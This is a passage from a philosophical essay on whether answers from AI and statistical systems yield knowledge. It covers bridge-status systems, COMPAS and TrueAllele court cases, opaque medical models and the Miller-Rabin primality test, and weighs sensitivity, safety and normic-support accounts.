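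Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is close if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. When Default outputs "open", the probability of an error is 0.5%, compared with about 0.01% for Lookup. A threshold of 0.1% would therefore make Default's answer unsafe and Lookup's safe, which seems right. But any test of closeness based on probability would also make Ana's belief about her ticket safe.

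Normic support depends on Carla's evidence. If she knows that Default always outputs "open", its answer gives her no normic support, because some bridges are closed and this one being closed would need no special explanation. If she knows that Lookup reads the register, its answer does give her normic support, because a closed bridge would appear as open only if somebody had made a mistake. But if she has only an answer and a certificate, she cannot tell which kind of system produced the answer. For all she knows, an error would be one of the expected exceptions, so her evidence does not normically support the claim that the bridge is open.

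| Condition | Default says "open" | Lookup says "open" | Does it matter whether Carla knows how the system works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Fails | Passes | No |
| Safety | Depends on the bridge and on how we judge the method | Passes if the entry could not easily have been wrong | No |
| Normic support | Fails | Passes only if she has evidence that it reads a record | Yes |

The verdict on Carla therefore depends on an old disagreement about knowledge. If knowledge only requires her belief to be connected to the fact in the right way, she can know that the bridge is open by using Lookup, even though she could not explain why Lookup is better than Default. If she also needs evidence of that connection, the certificate does not provide it.

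### Systems between the two

Most real systems are more complicated than Default or Lookup. Vandenburgh describes a model that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers had taken the positive and negative images from different collections, and the model learned to use differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. The model may also have used real signs of disease. Vandenburgh argues that a correct diagnosis is unsafe if the irrelevant feature could easily have produced the same output for a healthy patient.

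Using an irrelevant feature does not always make a model unsafe. In another of his examples, a model has to report whether a number *x* is 0 or 1. It calculates *x* + 0.3*xy*, where *y* is an irrelevant number that is also 0 or 1, and reports "1" if the result is above 0.5. The result is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, so the model answers correctly whatever *y* is.

Whether a test result provides knowledge also depends on where the test is used. A Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may provide knowledge in a hospital where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct Covid diagnosis is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same result.

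Language models raise the same issue. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a model that completes a sentence about the first person to walk on the moon with "Neil Armstrong". He argues that it does so because those words are the most likely continuation in its training data, not because it stands in the right causal relationship to the fact. That contrast is too sharp. People wrote those words so often because Armstrong was first, so the fact helps to explain the output.

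The same may be true of "1931", or the model may have picked a plausible year for a bridge of that type. If it guessed, its answer is closer to Default, even if the year is right.

### Software evidence in court

*Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) compares two American cases that resemble Default and Lookup. It applies Smith's normic account to the question of whether a program's output is naked statistical evidence.

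In *State v. Loomis*, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because a program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend. COMPAS compares a person's history and interview answers with data about similar people. If someone with a high score never offends again, nothing needs special explanation, because the score only reflects what such people tend to do. Schmidt and her co-authors contrast the score with a mother's statement that her son has been on a downward spiral for years. If he suddenly stopped offending, that would call for an explanation, such as a new relationship. They conclude that only the mother's evidence is individualised.

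In the other case, a court convicted Martell Chubbs in 2016 of a murder committed in 1977. Only DNA connected him with the crime. A program called TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues took the possible culprits to be the roughly 800,000 African-American men in California in 1977, and put the probability that Chubbs left the sample at more than 99.9999999999%.

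Smith denies that a DNA match alone normically supports guilt, because a coincidental match would need no special explanation. Schmidt and colleagues disagree, arguing that evidence always normically supports the claim that best explains it. They think the court can infer that Chubbs left the sample, since that best explains the match. A single fact about his DNA would then account for both the trace at the scene and his profile in the database, while the alternative requires a second man, a separate chain of events and an extraordinary coincidence.

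The argument is attractive, but it relies on probability more than a normic account should. An earlier laboratory had estimated that one Black person in 10,000 would match the trace. At that rate, we would expect about 80 coincidental matches among 800,000 men, and the probability that Chubbs was the source would be only about 1.2%. His guilt would still involve one chain of events and a coincidental match two, but few people would think that his guilt was the best explanation. The simpler causal story is the better explanation only if a coincidental match is improbable enough.

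Even so, asking for the best explanation of an answer is a good way to tell the two bridge systems apart. When Lookup outputs "open", the best explanation is usually that the bridge is open and a clerk recorded this, whereas the best explanation of the same output from Default is that Default always outputs "open". Carla can't use this test if she doesn't know which system she is using.

### Tracking the truth over many cases

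Chiao is more sympathetic to statistics. He objects that sensitivity depends only on what would have happened in one case if the facts had been different. He thinks it is at least as reasonable to ask how well a method tracks the truth over many cases, and proposes the measures doctors use to assess medical tests, such as the share of true cases the method detects and the share of false ones it excludes.

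Chiao's main example is the rule that anyone who was in the prison yard is guilty. Within the yard, this rule detects all 99 guilty prisoners but does not exclude the innocent one. If the 9,900 people in the surrounding town are also suspects, it correctly excludes all of them, which is 99.99% of the 9,901 innocent people. (Chiao gives the figure as 0.99, but his counts imply 0.9999.) The rule therefore looks excellent when the town is included, even though it looks useless within the yard. Chiao thinks the right population to use depends on whom we already had reason to suspect, and that excluding people whom nobody suspected does not count in a method's favor.

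These measures can differ between systems with the same error rate. Default identifies every open bridge but no closed ones, while Lookup identifies 99.5% of the open bridges and 98% of the closed ones. A probabilistic account of truth-tracking can therefore explain why Lookup is better, but the certificate omits these percentages.

This doesn't refute premise 2, however. Chiao defends accurate verdicts and takes no position on whether knowledge requires sensitivity. A court might be right to adopt the most accurate method available even if nobody would learn from it whether a particular defendant was guilty.

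### Doctors who cannot check an answer

Doctors often have to tell patients what a system has predicted. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on responsibility in medicine, discusses when a doctor can reasonably treat a system's probability as knowledge about the individual patient.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a position called computational reliabilism. If a program for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor is justified in believing that it has given the right dose, even if nobody can follow its workings. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

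- tests against known solutions and experimental results
- checks that the results do not depend on quirks of the model
- a record of successful use
- the judgment of experts

An error-rate certificate would be evidence of the first kind. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace such evidence, because the explanation of an opaque program usually comes from another program, which somebody would also have to check.

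Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that records of use and expert judgment help only where people already agree on how to use a system. In medicine and criminal justice, introducing these systems often disrupts that agreement. They worry that computational reliabilism may assume the understanding of reliability that it is supposed to provide.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opaque systems can deprive doctors of knowledge. In their example, a doctor uses an opaque system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. He cannot check the output, such systems can malfunction, and the stakes are high. They argue that if the resulting belief is true, he is lucky, and that luck is incompatible with knowledge. They propose a version of safety, Safety*, based on how easily the belief could be false from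 the doctor's perspective. They conclude that the belief could easily be false despite his evidence that the system is reliable.

If enough depended on the bridge, similar reasoning would probably count against Carla even if she had used Lookup, since from her perspective it could just as well have been Default. This verdict is more plausible for Carla than for every doctor who uses an opaque device. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors are responsible for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. If not knowing how a device works and whether it has malfunctioned were enough to rule out knowledge, doctors would learn little from scanners either. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten could reply that doctors can often check a scan against other evidence. If so, being unable to check an output may matter more than opacity itself.

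The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a belief can be justified without being knowledge. Vandenburgh accepts that people are often justified in believing an accurate model but argues that they may still not know that it is right. Under the knowledge norm, a doctor in that position should not flatly assert the model's prediction. Under a norm that requires only justification, he might be allowed to, unless the norm requires, as Kvanvig's does, the kind of justification that could lead to knowledge.

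Doctors may also owe patients more than knowledge that a recommendation is correct. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses a system that recommends removing both of a cancer patient's breasts. A doctor who can say only that the system is accurate cannot tell her why it ranks this treatment above the others, so they cannot properly make the decision together. Holm allows that validation alone may be enough for some other medical decisions. His argument is about what the patient needs to make a choice, and it would apply even if the doctor knew the recommendation was correct.

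### Tests for prime numbers

In 1980 Michael Rabin, building on work by Gary Miller, published a test that checks whether a number *n* is prime or composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). Its error-rate guarantee is much stronger than any in the previous sections.

The test looks for witnesses, which are numbers smaller than *n* that prove *n* is composite. A prime has no witnesses, but if *n* is composite and greater than 4, more than three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses. A computer picks *k* numbers below *n* at random and checks each one. It reports that *n* is composite if it finds a witness and prime if it doesn't. A composite number has less than a 1 in 4 chance of passing each check, so the probability that it passes all *k* is less than 4<sup>−*k*</sup>. With 20 checks, that is less than one in a trillion.

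This bound holds for every composite number, because the only randomness is in the computer's choices. It therefore avoids the main weakness of a marginal guarantee, since a mathematician who asks only about unusual numbers has the same protection as everyone else.

However, 4<sup>−*k*</sup> limits the probability that the test reports a composite number as "prime", which does not directly limit the probability that a "prime" report is wrong. About one in 700 numbers with 300 digits is prime, so picking such numbers at random yields about 699 composites for each prime. After five rounds, the bound would allow an average of 699/1,024, or about 0.68, composites to pass for each prime, so as many as 41% of the "prime" reports could be wrong. After 20 rounds, fewer than one in a billion could be. The real error rates are much lower, because most composite numbers have far more witnesses than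 the theorem guarantees.

The philosopher Don Fallis argues that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to refuse results established in this way. One argument for his view is that mathematicians accept long deductive proofs, which surely contain undetected mistakes more often than once in a trillion.

Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* replies with a closure argument. Suppose a mathematician knows from the test that *n* is prime. She also knows that primes have no witnesses, so she can deduce that any given untested number is not a witness. But that conclusion looks like a lottery proposition. Hamami compares it to drawing balls from an urn in which either every ball is white or more than three quarters are black. After 20 white balls, the urn is very probably all white, but he doubts that anyone knows that the next ball won't be black.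 The possibility that there are no black balls doesn't remove the doubt, because DeRose's ticket holders seem not to know that they have lost even when a lottery probably has no winner.

If the argument relied only on this deduction, it would also rule out learning from a newspaper that a ticket lost. If Ana learns from the newspaper that her ticket lost, she can deduce that the paper did not misreport a win as a loss. Few people conclude that she learns nothing from the newspaper.

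Hamami also argues that the mathematician has evidence against her conclusion, because she knows in advance that the test will sometimes pass a composite number. But this does not distinguish the test from ordinary sources either, since Ana knows that newspapers sometimes print the wrong number.

His appeal to normic support is stronger. A misprint needs an explanation, but a composite number can pass the test just because the computer happened to pick no witnesses. So the test does not normically support the claim that *n* is prime, however many rounds it includes. After 50 rounds, though, it does provide what Smith calls approximate normic support, a weaker relation. A composite number then has less than one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of passing by bad luck, so if the result were wrong, the most likely cause would be a fault in the program or the computer, which would be a special explanation.

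The test does much better on sensitivity, but the condition needs some adjustment because a prime number could not have been composite, and it is unclear what would have happened if it had been. Hamami uses a version by the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, based on the probability that someone would not believe a claim, given that the claim is false. The belief that *n* is prime easily meets this condition. On Roush's theory, the mathematician can then know by deduction that the untested numbers are not witnesses. Hamami finds that absurd and concludes that the mathematician knows only that *n* is very probably prime.

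The case for knowledge is stronger with Rabin's test than with a lottery. A program could say "composite" about every 300-digit number and be right 99.86% of the time without doing arithmetic, just as Default is usually right without checking bridges. Rabin's test examines the number itself and would almost certainly detect that it was composite if it were. Anyone who thinks a cold-hit DNA match can give jurors knowledge should probably say the same about a long enough primality test, because both results depend on the particular person or number tested and would be wrong only by an extraordinary coincidence. People who accept Smith's original condition will deny that either gives knowledge.

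### Knowing the answer and knowing that the procedure rarely errs

A system's certificate has the same structure as a primality test, because a system whose true risk is above 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The developers' belief that the risk is at most 1% is therefore fairly sensitive, meaning that if the risk had been higher, they would most probably not have issued the certificate.

That 5% is easy to misread in the same way as 4<sup>−*k*</sup>. Suppose developers test 1,000 systems, of which 50 never make mistakes and 950 have error rates just above 1%. All 50 perfect systems pass, and so do about 47 of the others. Almost half of the certified systems then have a higher error rate than their certificates allow. Grote and colleagues stress that guarantees of this kind hold only before anyone draws the test sample. Once the developers have their sample, it may be misleading, and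 the guarantee doesn't show whether it is.

So the claim that a system rarely errs can have the same problem as the answers it is supposed to support. A lucky sample needs no special explanation, and a 5% chance of certifying a bad system is far higher than Ana's chance of winning. Developers can reduce that 5% chance by using more calibration questions, just as extra rounds of a primality test reduce its chance of error.

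Even if Carla does know that the system rarely errs, closure does not give her knowledge that the bridge opened in 1931, because she cannot deduce that from the error rate. She can deduce at most that the answer is very probably correct, and only if she has no reason to think her question is unusually difficult. Similarly, Ana can deduce from the odds only that her ticket almost certainly lost.

A user of Lookup also does not need to know the error rate to know the answer. Someone who reads the opening date on a plaque can know it without having thought about how often plaques are wrong. On accounts that do not require evidence of the connection, a user can likewise know that a bridge is open without having heard of Lookup's certificate. The certificate can still give her a good reason to trust Lookup, especially if someone challenges her.

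Some claims are about probability, and for these a population figure may be the right kind of evidence. Chiao gives the example of bail hearings, where the court has to decide how likely the accused is to flee or reoffend, not whether he will. Similarly, a doctor might properly tell a patient that women with her test results have a 10% risk of recurrence, but he would need a different kind of evidence to say flatly that her cancer will not return.

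A system's developers may know more about its answers than its users do. Default's developers know that it never checks the bridge, so they have only the statistic about bridges, and the argument against asserting its answers applies fully to them. Lookup's developers know that it reads the register, and they could share that knowledge by displaying the register entry with each answer. Carla would then have the highway authority's record as her reason for saying that the Mill Lane bridge is open.
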